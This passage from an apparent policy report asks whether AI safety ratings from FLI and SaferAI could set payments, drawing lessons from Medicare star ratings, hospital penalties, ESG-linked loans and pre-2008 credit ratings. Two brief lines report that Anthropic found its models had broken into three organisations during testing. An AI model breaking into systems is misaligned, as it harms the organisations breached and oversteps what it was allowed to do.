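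Humana also challenged CMS's scoring of its foreign-language call centre services, but it lost, and its rating stayed at 3.5 stars, according to KFF Health News' *After Second Loss In Court, Humana's Contested MA Star Rating Will Stick* (2025). Courts will make CMS follow its own rules, but they won't restore a star that an insurer lost to bad luck under those rules.

### When a court removed 20 measures

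Clover Health won a much broader case in May 2026. The judge ruled out ten measures because the law didn't let CMS use the kind of data they relied on, and ten more because CMS hadn't consulted the public properly, according to National Law Review's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework*. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings* notes that Clover had claimed its old rating cost it about $120 million.

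Clover again gained half a star from the choice of measures in the 2027 ratings. Its main plans got 5 stars without the disputed measures, and Clover said they would have got 4.5 with them.

The ruling covered only Clover, but CMS recalculated every insurer's bonus rating and applied only the increases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Unpacking CMS' decision to recalculate 2026 MA star ratings*, analysts at the research firm Capstone thought UnitedHealthcare's largest contract would have dropped from 4.5 stars to 4 if CMS had applied decreases too. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Elevance Health objected that CMS had left out 18 measures for other insurers and that some of these differed from the ones the judge had excluded for Clover. Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal court denies Elevance's bid for emergency 2026 star ratings recalculation* reported that a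 judge refused to order an emergency recalculation because Elevance had waited too long, but let the case continue.

KFF estimates that the recalculation will add about $600 million to bonus payments in 2027. CMS has appealed against the Clover ruling, so the change may not last. CMS could afford to raise ratings without lowering any because taxpayers cover the difference. A levy with rebate has no outside funding, so correcting one company's payment means taking money from another.

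### Gaming the stars, and what CMS changed

Insurers also found that they could raise their ratings, without improving anything, by merging a low-rated contract into a high-rated one. The members who moved then counted as being in a high-rated plan. Congress stopped most of this in 2018 by requiring CMS to average the ratings of merged contracts, weighted by membership.

Another weakness is that several plans can share a contract, and therefore a rating, even if they serve different places and kinds of patients. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, concluded in 2023 that quality reporting could "no longer provide an accurate description of the quality of care" across these plans, according to the Medicare Rights Center.

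In April 2026, CMS decided to drop 11 measures from its plan ratings because they covered administrative processes or because nearly all plans did well on them. This should make the ratings better at separating good plans from bad ones. But more plans will probably qualify for bonuses without these measures, and KFF reports a projected cost of $18.6 billion over ten years.

### Penalties for the worst quarter of hospitals

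Medicare's programme for hospital-acquired conditions imposes penalties but offers no bonuses. Since October 2014, it has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on harms such as infections, pressure sores and falls. Medicare calculates part of the score from hospitals' bills and the rest from infections that hospitals report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first round cost about 720 hospitals a total of roughly $370 million.

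A hospital with $100 million in affected revenue loses $1 million if it ranks just inside the worst quarter, and nothing if it ranks just outside. Congress also fixed the share at a quarter, so CMS would have to penalise just as many hospitals even if every hospital halved its infection rate.

Infections of any one kind are rare, so chance has a large effect on a hospital's results. CMS compares the number of infections at a hospital with the number predicted for its patients. Suppose a hospital with average care is predicted to have two bloodstream infections in a year. If infections occur independently, it has about a 14% chance of having none and looking perfect, and about the same chance of having four or more and looking at least twice as bad as average.

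The overall score combines several measures, so some of this luck cancels out. But if chance still caused half of the variation in overall scores, and the scores and errors were normally distributed, about four in ten of the penalised hospitals wouldn't really belong in the worst quarter. If chance caused only 30% of the variation, nearly three in ten wouldn't. The 50% and 30% figures are hypothetical, but they show how many mistakes a cut-off can produce even when a score is fairly reliable.

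There is also evidence that the penalties fall on the wrong hospitals. Rajaram, Chung, Kinnier and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties*, rated hospitals on other signs of quality, such as accreditation and results on other measures. Medicare had penalised about two-thirds of the highest-rated hospitals, but only about one in eight of the lowest-rated. Some of the highly rated hospitals may treat sicker patients than the formula allows for, and they may also look harder for complications. In a 2013 study of blood clots after surgery, Bilimoria and colleagues found that hospitals that did more scans reported more clots.

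The cut-off has at least made it easier to study whether the penalties work. Hospitals just on either side of it are very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the penalty. *Changes in Hospital Safety Following Penalties* (Sankaran, Sukul, Nuliyalu and colleagues, 2019) used this comparison and found no significant effect on hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths.

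CMS replaced the scoring formula in the programme's fourth year. *Measurement Matters* (Vsevolozhskaya et al., 2021) found that the new formula by itself changed which hospitals lost money. Hospitals can ask CMS to correct errors in its calculations, but unlike SCAN, they cannot legally challenge the method in court.

### Loans tied to ESG ratings

Sustainability-linked loans are the closest parallel to a payment based on AI safety ratings, because much of the evidence comes from the borrower. In 2017, a group of banks led by ING gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line with an interest rate tied to the company's score from Sustainalytics, an ESG rating agency. Many later loans instead use targets, such as cutting emissions or workplace injuries, and the borrower usually reports its own progress.

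The sums per company are small. Good or bad performance typically changes the interest rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a fully drawn €1 billion loan, a change of 0.05 points comes to €500,000 a year. But lenders made hundreds of billions of dollars in new loans of this kind in 2021.

ESG raters often disagree with one another, and a rater can also revise its past scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2020) compared two copies of the same ratings from the data company Refinitiv, downloaded two years apart. The later copy had different scores for the same companies in the same years, and the median score was nearly a fifth lower. Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to earlier years. A loan contract that ties interest to a rating would need to specify which version counts, or a company could owe more interest for conduct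 that the rater had originally scored well.

Easy targets are a bigger problem, because the borrower and the bank negotiate the target and neither has much reason to make it hard. The borrower wants cheaper credit and a green label, while the bank may want to count the loan towards its sustainability goals. In 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wrote to banks about weak incentives, conflicts of interest and unambitious targets in this market. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh, 2022) found that borrowers who disclosed little about the terms of these loans tended to get worse ESG scores afterwards.

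The lenders' trade associations tightened their voluntary principles in 2021 to require an outside check, at least once a year, on whether the borrower had met its targets. The check makes it harder to lie about emissions, but it doesn't help if the company would have met the target anyway. The European Union adopted a law in 2024 to supervise ESG rating agencies, including their conflicts of interest, but it lets them choose their own methods.

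### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually given as a letter grade, with AAA the highest. To rate an ordinary company, the agencies could use decades of data on defaults, audited accounts and private information from the company.

American regulators started to rely on these opinions in 1936, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Regulators later used ratings to decide what money-market funds could buy and how much capital banks and brokers needed. Under a 2001 rule, a bank that held $100 million of securities backed by mortgages or other loans needed about $8 million of capital if the securities were rated BBB, but only $1.6 million if they were rated AAA or AA. A high rating therefore saved the bank money even if nobody learned anything from it.

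This changed what the agencies were selling. An investor who pays for a rating to avoid losses wants it to be accurate, but a bank that needs one to satisfy a rule may be happy with any rating that is high enough. Regulators also recognised only a few agencies for these purposes, so an agency with a poor record could still expect business.

In the 1970s, the main bond rating agencies stopped relying on fees from investors and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests whether this change affected ratings, using the fact that Moody's began charging issuers before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. While S&P still charged investors, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once S&P also charged issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

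The conflict was worse for mortgage securities. A few investment banks put together many of the deals, and they could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. They could also adjust a deal until it just qualified for a triple-A. The agencies had little history by which to judge these securities and generally didn't check the data on the underlying mortgages. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied securities that pooled other debts and found that a leading agency often gave triple-A ratings to a larger part of a deal than its own model supported.

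The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that credit rating agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006. Falling house prices explain part of this, but the agencies were supposed to allow for such falls.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge risk. It also created an office to inspect the rating agencies and made them easier to sue. But issuers still pay for most ratings, and many banking rules outside the United States use them.

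One of Dodd-Frank's liability changes backfired almost immediately. It exposed a rating agency to lawsuits if an issuer included the agency's rating in an official sales document, so the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Issuers of some securities were legally required to include one, and the market for those securities stalled. Within days, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said they wouldn't enforce the requirement.

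### What made a scheme hold up

The two Medicare schemes have lasted, although the hospital penalties are hard to defend. Medicare's star ratings of insurers have held up best in court and in practice, partly because outsiders check much of the data. Independent auditors review the clinical results that insurers report, and approved companies survey the members, so an insurer can't raise its score just by describing its care more favorably.

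CMS also rates many contracts. *Medicare Releases 2027 Star Ratings for Plans* (Mundo Now, 2026) reports that 188 contracts with drug coverage earned four or more stars in the 2027 ratings. That was nearly 37% of such contracts, so CMS rated about 500. This is enough to see how scores spread out and where a cut-off would fall. Having many companies to rate isn't enough by itself, as the hospital programme shows, because each score must also be based on enough events.

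CMS tests the reliability of its survey measures and leaves out results that are too noisy. Alignment Health argued in court that this test should apply to each survey question, but the judge accepted that several related questions can give a reliable result together (*Alignment Health Opinion and Order*, 2025). Publishing a test like this lets a company argue about the size of the error before it loses money. But CMS doesn't apply such a test to the final rating. If it did, it would have had trouble treating 3.749565 and 3.75 as different.

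Appeals have corrected mistakes, including the French phone call. But CMS's own appeals process doesn't cover its method or cut-offs, so insurers have to go to court to challenge those. Suing is practical for a company with $250 million at stake, but a smaller company might not be able to afford it.

The star ratings are weakest where a tiny difference in score causes a big difference in payment. Elevance missed a cut-off by 0.000435 stars, with $375 million at stake. If that money had been phased in evenly over the half star below the cut-off, the miss would have cost the company about $330,000.

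Medicare already uses a levy with rebate in another programme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. It withholds 2% of each hospital's basic inpatient payments and returns the whole amount to hospitals according to their scores, with no cut-off at which the payment jumps. The lack of a cut-off avoids disputes like Elevance's, but the programme hasn't clearly made hospitals better. *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Ryan, Krinsky, Maurer and Dimick, 2017) found no improvement in how hospitals treated patients or in what patients thought of their care.

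## Could today's AI safety ratings decide a payment?

Today's ratings aren't good enough to decide a payment, except perhaps one that depends only on a very wide gap between companies. No insurer, lender, investor or government appears to use Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades or SaferAI scores to decide payments yet, and no proposal for a levy seems to use them either.

### Where money already depends on AI safety

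Stelling and colleagues say that investors can use assessments like SaferAI's to judge their exposure to AI risks, but no fund or bank appears to have said publicly that it does. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions reports that investors ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering in its stock market launch. They did so despite Anthropic's C+ in the index, which some of them may have read.

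Insurance is the most natural use for a safety rating because premiums depend on risk, but the few insurers that cover AI errors do their own checks. They often set their terms by simulating how likely a system is to make mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These simulations test a model at a particular job, so the insurer doesn't need a rating of the company that built it.

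The cover available is also small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' possible liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market launch that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Many insurers are moving to exclude AI altogether. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law.

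The ratings also cover different risks from those insurers mostly see. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated in intellectual property. SaferAI's criteria are about catastrophes, and most of FLI's domains have little to do with copyright. So even a perfect rating of how well a developer guards against bioweapons might not help an insurer predict the most likely claims.

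Companies that buy AI systems have a scheme closer to a procurement rule, but it grades models rather than developers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, offers free risk scorecards for choosing and approving models. *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*, a post about these scorecards, reports scores from 47 to 94 out of 100, with a median of 81, and suggests that buyers could set a minimum score, such as 75. A buyer who did this would accept some of a developer's models and refuse others.

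Governments are also moving towards doing their own safety checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. None of the bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, relies on a published grade.

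### A hypothetical levy on FLI's scores

Suppose a government tied payments to FLI's index at $100 million per grade point. Or suppose it used the letters instead, at $30 million per step. Most letters are 0.3 grade points apart, so the two versions charge about the same overall. This is what each would have done to the companies between December 2025 and July 2026:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | At $100 million per grade point | At $30 million per letter step |
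|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −$1 million | $0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −$3 million | −$30 million |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −$7 million | $0 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +$22 million | +$30 million |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −$24 million | −$30 million |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −$11 million | $0 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −$52 million | −$60 million |
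| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −$55 million | −$60 million |

OpenAI's fall of 0.03 costs it $3 million in the first version and $30 million in the second. Google DeepMind fell more than twice as far, but pays $7 million in the first version and nothing in the second. Under the second version, OpenAI's lawyers could contest the $30 million because FLI misprinted the company's C as a C+.

Some of these payments would be mistakes. If the standard error of FLI's overall scores is 0.13, the lower of the two hypothetical figures, a company whose true score is 0.05 below a cut-off is only 0.38 standard errors away from it. FLI would then place that company above the cut-off about 35% of the time. With the higher figure, 0.24, FLI would do so about 42% of the time.

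Companies further from a cut-off aren't much less likely to get the wrong letter, because each letter covers a narrow range of scores. A company whose true score was in the middle of a band 0.3 wide would get the wrong letter about one time in four if the standard error were 0.13, and more than half the time if it were 0.24.

Charging by the grade point removes the sudden jumps but not the error in the grades. With a standard error of 0.13, a company's bill would typically be wrong by $13 million, more than four times what OpenAI would pay for the fall in its grade in July.

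Another problem with a levy with rebate is that each company's payment depends on which other companies FLI includes. Suppose the government charged companies $100 million for each grade point below the average of all nine and paid companies above it at the same rate. The July average is 1.27, so Anthropic would receive $139 million, Meta would receive about $5 million and Mistral would pay $94 million. Without Mistral, which FLI added in July, the average would have been 1.39 and Meta would have paid $7 million. Adding Mistral would therefore have left each of the other eight companies about $12 million better off.

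### How companies would raise their scores

In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". There are 20 suggestions, counting repeats and one addressed to every company. The table sorts them by whether a company would have to change what it does or could get by with a document:

| Suggestion | Company | What it changes |
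|---|---|---|
| Do more risk assessment and publish it | xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Conduct |
| Invest more in outside testing and disclose more about it | Google DeepMind | Conduct |
| Fix an extreme weakness to jailbreaks | DeepSeek | Conduct |
| Invest much more in safety research | Meta | Conduct |
| Rebuild lost safety teams | OpenAI | Conduct |
| Keep the non-profit's role strong | OpenAI | Conduct |
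| Coordinate the safety and policy teams better | Google DeepMind | Conduct, though outsiders can't easily check |
| Publish the whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | Paperwork |
| Publish or improve a safety framework | xAI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Paperwork, until the company acts on it |
| Explain which risk each test relates to | Anthropic | Paperwork |
| Publish results for models without safeguards | Google DeepMind | Paperwork, if the tests already exist |
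| Publish a plan for controlling very advanced AI | All | Paperwork |

The 20 suggestions include ten of each kind. But most of the ones that would do the most to reduce risk are expensive, and rebuilding a safety team takes considerable effort, so a company that wanted a quick rebate would start with the documents.

Some of those documents are worth having. A former employee can use a public whistleblowing policy, and California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework. But the levy could pay too much for them. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain evenly, raising a company's grade for publishing a whistleblowing policy from an F to an A+ would add 0.18 to its overall score, worth $18 million at $100 million per point. The same improvement in dangerous-capability evaluations would be worth only $12 million, though the tests cost far more than posting a policy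 online. Endorsing FLI's statement on superintelligence and answering its survey could each be worth $7 million.

The reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, so the real prices would be different. That might make the index harder to game, but only because companies wouldn't know how much each item counts toward their score.

SaferAI's ratings would be easier to game, because its researchers publish a suggested improvement for every mark. At a hypothetical $1 million per percentage point, a company with the median score of 18% would earn $33 million by copying its competitors' best commitments, which would raise its score to 51%. It would take 33 of California's maximum fines to cancel out that gain. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, and a payment would strengthen that incentive.

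Tying payments to the ratings would also discourage companies from being honest about incidents. Anthropic went back through its test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If reporting such an incident could cost a company tens of millions of dollars, its managers would have a reason not to look for one.

### What a court would ask

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the index on its home page alongside campaigns such as "Protect What's Human". A campaign group can legitimately publish grades, and outside experts do the grading, but FLI chooses those experts, the companies and the indicators. Mistral already says the method penalises open models. It would owe the most under the levy above, so it would have a strong reason to raise FLI's campaigning and its role in these choices in court.

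If the government imposed the charge, an American court would normally expect a law authorising it, a method the government had applied consistently, and reasons the company could check and challenge. FLI publishes its method and evidence, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, so a company can't find out which fact lowered its grade or whether a single reviewer was responsible.

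FLI's description of its grading in the July 2026 edition doesn't include a way to appeal. The July 2025 edition invited criticism by email, which is fine for a report card but wouldn't be enough if the grades decided a payment. A company would then need some way to correct mistakes like the apparent mix-up in OpenAI's survey answers.

American courts are also wary of laws that give private groups binding power over others without supervision by a public agency. An agency could review FLI's grades before using them, but it would need to see the individual grades to review them properly.

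The government would probably have to drop two of the Information Sharing indicators, one on endorsing FLI's statement and the other on companies' involvement in shaping AI safety laws. Charging companies more for refusing to sign a political statement or for opposing a bill would very likely violate the First Amendment.

SaferAI would do better at giving reasons, because it publishes the quotation and the argument behind each mark. Lawyers for G42's competitors would still ask about SaferAI's role in G42's framework, which it helped write and then graded. A company could also avoid the charge by not publishing a framework, unless the law required one.

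Private contracts face fewer of these obstacles. A bank and a borrower can agree to use almost any rating, and a court would mostly enforce their agreement. Insurers have less freedom in the regulated part of the American market. States there generally expect differences in premiums to reflect differences in expected losses, but nobody has the loss records to show that a developer rated C costs less to insure than one rated D.

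### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for using the ratings is that the alternative may be worse. If insurers exclude AI risks or charge every developer the same, a developer gets no insurance benefit from being careful. A rating doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on that. If FLI's scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with expected losses, an insurer who used them properly could reduce the squared error of a flat premium by about a quarter (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

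To use safety ratings properly, though, we need to know how strongly they correlate with risk. An insurer normally learns this from past claims and gives a rating less weight if it predicts them badly. If the correlation were zero, a levy of $100 million per grade point would just add random charges.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers already grade local communities on how strictly they enforce safety codes and set prices accordingly, which encourages governments to adopt the codes. The think tank argues that a similar process could make AI safer and speed its adoption. But while insurers can check communities' grades against what happens in later storms and fires, they can't yet check AI developers' grades against later events.

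Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, offers a way to start without a record of losses. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The resulting estimates of what a disaster might cost would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether Anthropic is less likely than Meta to cause one.

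#### Broad bands

Supporters could also avoid most of the precision problem by using only two bands. Suppose the government put the cut-off at 1.67, halfway between Google DeepMind's 2.01 and Meta's 1.32. A company with Meta's score would end up in the upper band less than 1% of the time if the standard error were 0.13, and about 7% of the time if it were 0.24, both much lower than 35%.

With two bands, Anthropic could lose almost a full grade point without paying anything, and Mistral would have little hope of reaching the upper band soon, so neither would have much reason to improve. The wide gap between the bands also might not last. Meta gained 0.22 between the last two editions, and two more gains of that size would put it just above the cut-off.

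The bands also don't help if the scores measure the wrong thing. In July 2026 the upper band would have included OpenAI and Anthropic, when they were disclosing their models' break-ins. A government could reasonably reward them for testing and disclosing more than their rivals, but it would struggle to tell the public it was paying them for being safe.

#### Would money bring better data?

Insurers with their own money at stake sometimes pay to make things safer. LawAI, a legal think tank, gives examples from car insurance, including safety training programmes and research on headlight design. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would have to pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a good reason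 to ask each other hard questions, and the insurer could refuse to cover a company that wouldn't answer.

In both cases, the insurer learns things that aren't in a public grade. A levy based on FLI's index would reward companies for what they told FLI, without giving anyone a new right to inspect them. The levy would probably produce more data, but the data wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

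Companies have also been disclosing more without payment. More of them now answer FLI's survey, and some have followed its suggestions from July 2025. Anthropic, for example, published its whistleblowing policy, though Google still hasn't published its own. Payment might have led Google to do so, but so might a law requiring publication.

Having money at stake also doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should demand better practices in return for cover, but notes that they did the opposite before the 2008 financial crisis, when they guaranteed complex securities and made them look safer than they were.

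### What different repairs would fix

Raters and governments could make the ratings more suitable for payments in several ways. Each would remove a different defect:

| Repair | Defect it removes | Defect it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish individual grades, without names | Nobody outside FLI can see how far reviewers disagree | Reviewers may share a bias or a mistake |
| Have two people score separately | Nobody knows how often assessors agree | Both may rely on the same incomplete evidence |
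| Publish error margins | Tiny differences look meaningful | The errors are just as large |
| Combine several raters | One rater's views decide the payment | Raters share sources and may measure different things |
| Audit the evidence | False claims and undisclosed practices affect the score | A company may follow a weak policy perfectly |
| Pay only for large gaps | Chance decides who pays | Most companies have little reason to improve |

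FLI could publish the individual grades with almost no extra work, because it already has them. Publishing just the spread of grades in each domain would be enough to calculate error margins. SaferAI would first need a second, separate set of marks.

Error margins would allow a better payment rule, which could, for example, require payment only if two companies' scores differ by more than two standard errors of the difference. If the companies' errors are unrelated, the gap must be at least 0.37 when each score has a standard error of 0.13, and at least 0.68 when it is 0.24. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would just meet the stricter threshold, but OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would meet neither.

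Requiring a second rater to agree would shrink the list further. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, so that payment would be cancelled. Both ratings still put Anthropic and OpenAI clearly ahead of Meta and xAI. The ratings are precise enough that a government could defend paying for those gaps, but it would be running a very complicated scheme to reach a conclusion that few people dispute.

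Auditing would improve the evidence most, and the White House's deadline means frontier developers should soon have external auditors. Because the developers hire them, the auditors may face the same pressure that credit rating agencies faced before 2008. Outside testers can be more independent. Gray Swan, the start-up behind the tracker of model behaviour, says it funds its own public evaluations and controls its findings, according to iAfrica. But it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the tracker.

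None of the six repairs would show that companies with higher scores cause less harm. Showing this would require comparing several years of outcomes with grades the raters gave beforehand, and companies would spend those years learning how to score well.

A government that wanted to use financial incentives sooner could base them on a few facts that an auditor can check, instead of on the overall grade. For example, it could charge a developer that releases a model before outside testers have finished testing it, or one that doesn't run the tests its own framework promises. The developer would know what it had to do to avoid the charge. If it disputed the charge, the two sides could argue over test dates and access logs instead of whether its governance deserved a C or a C+.
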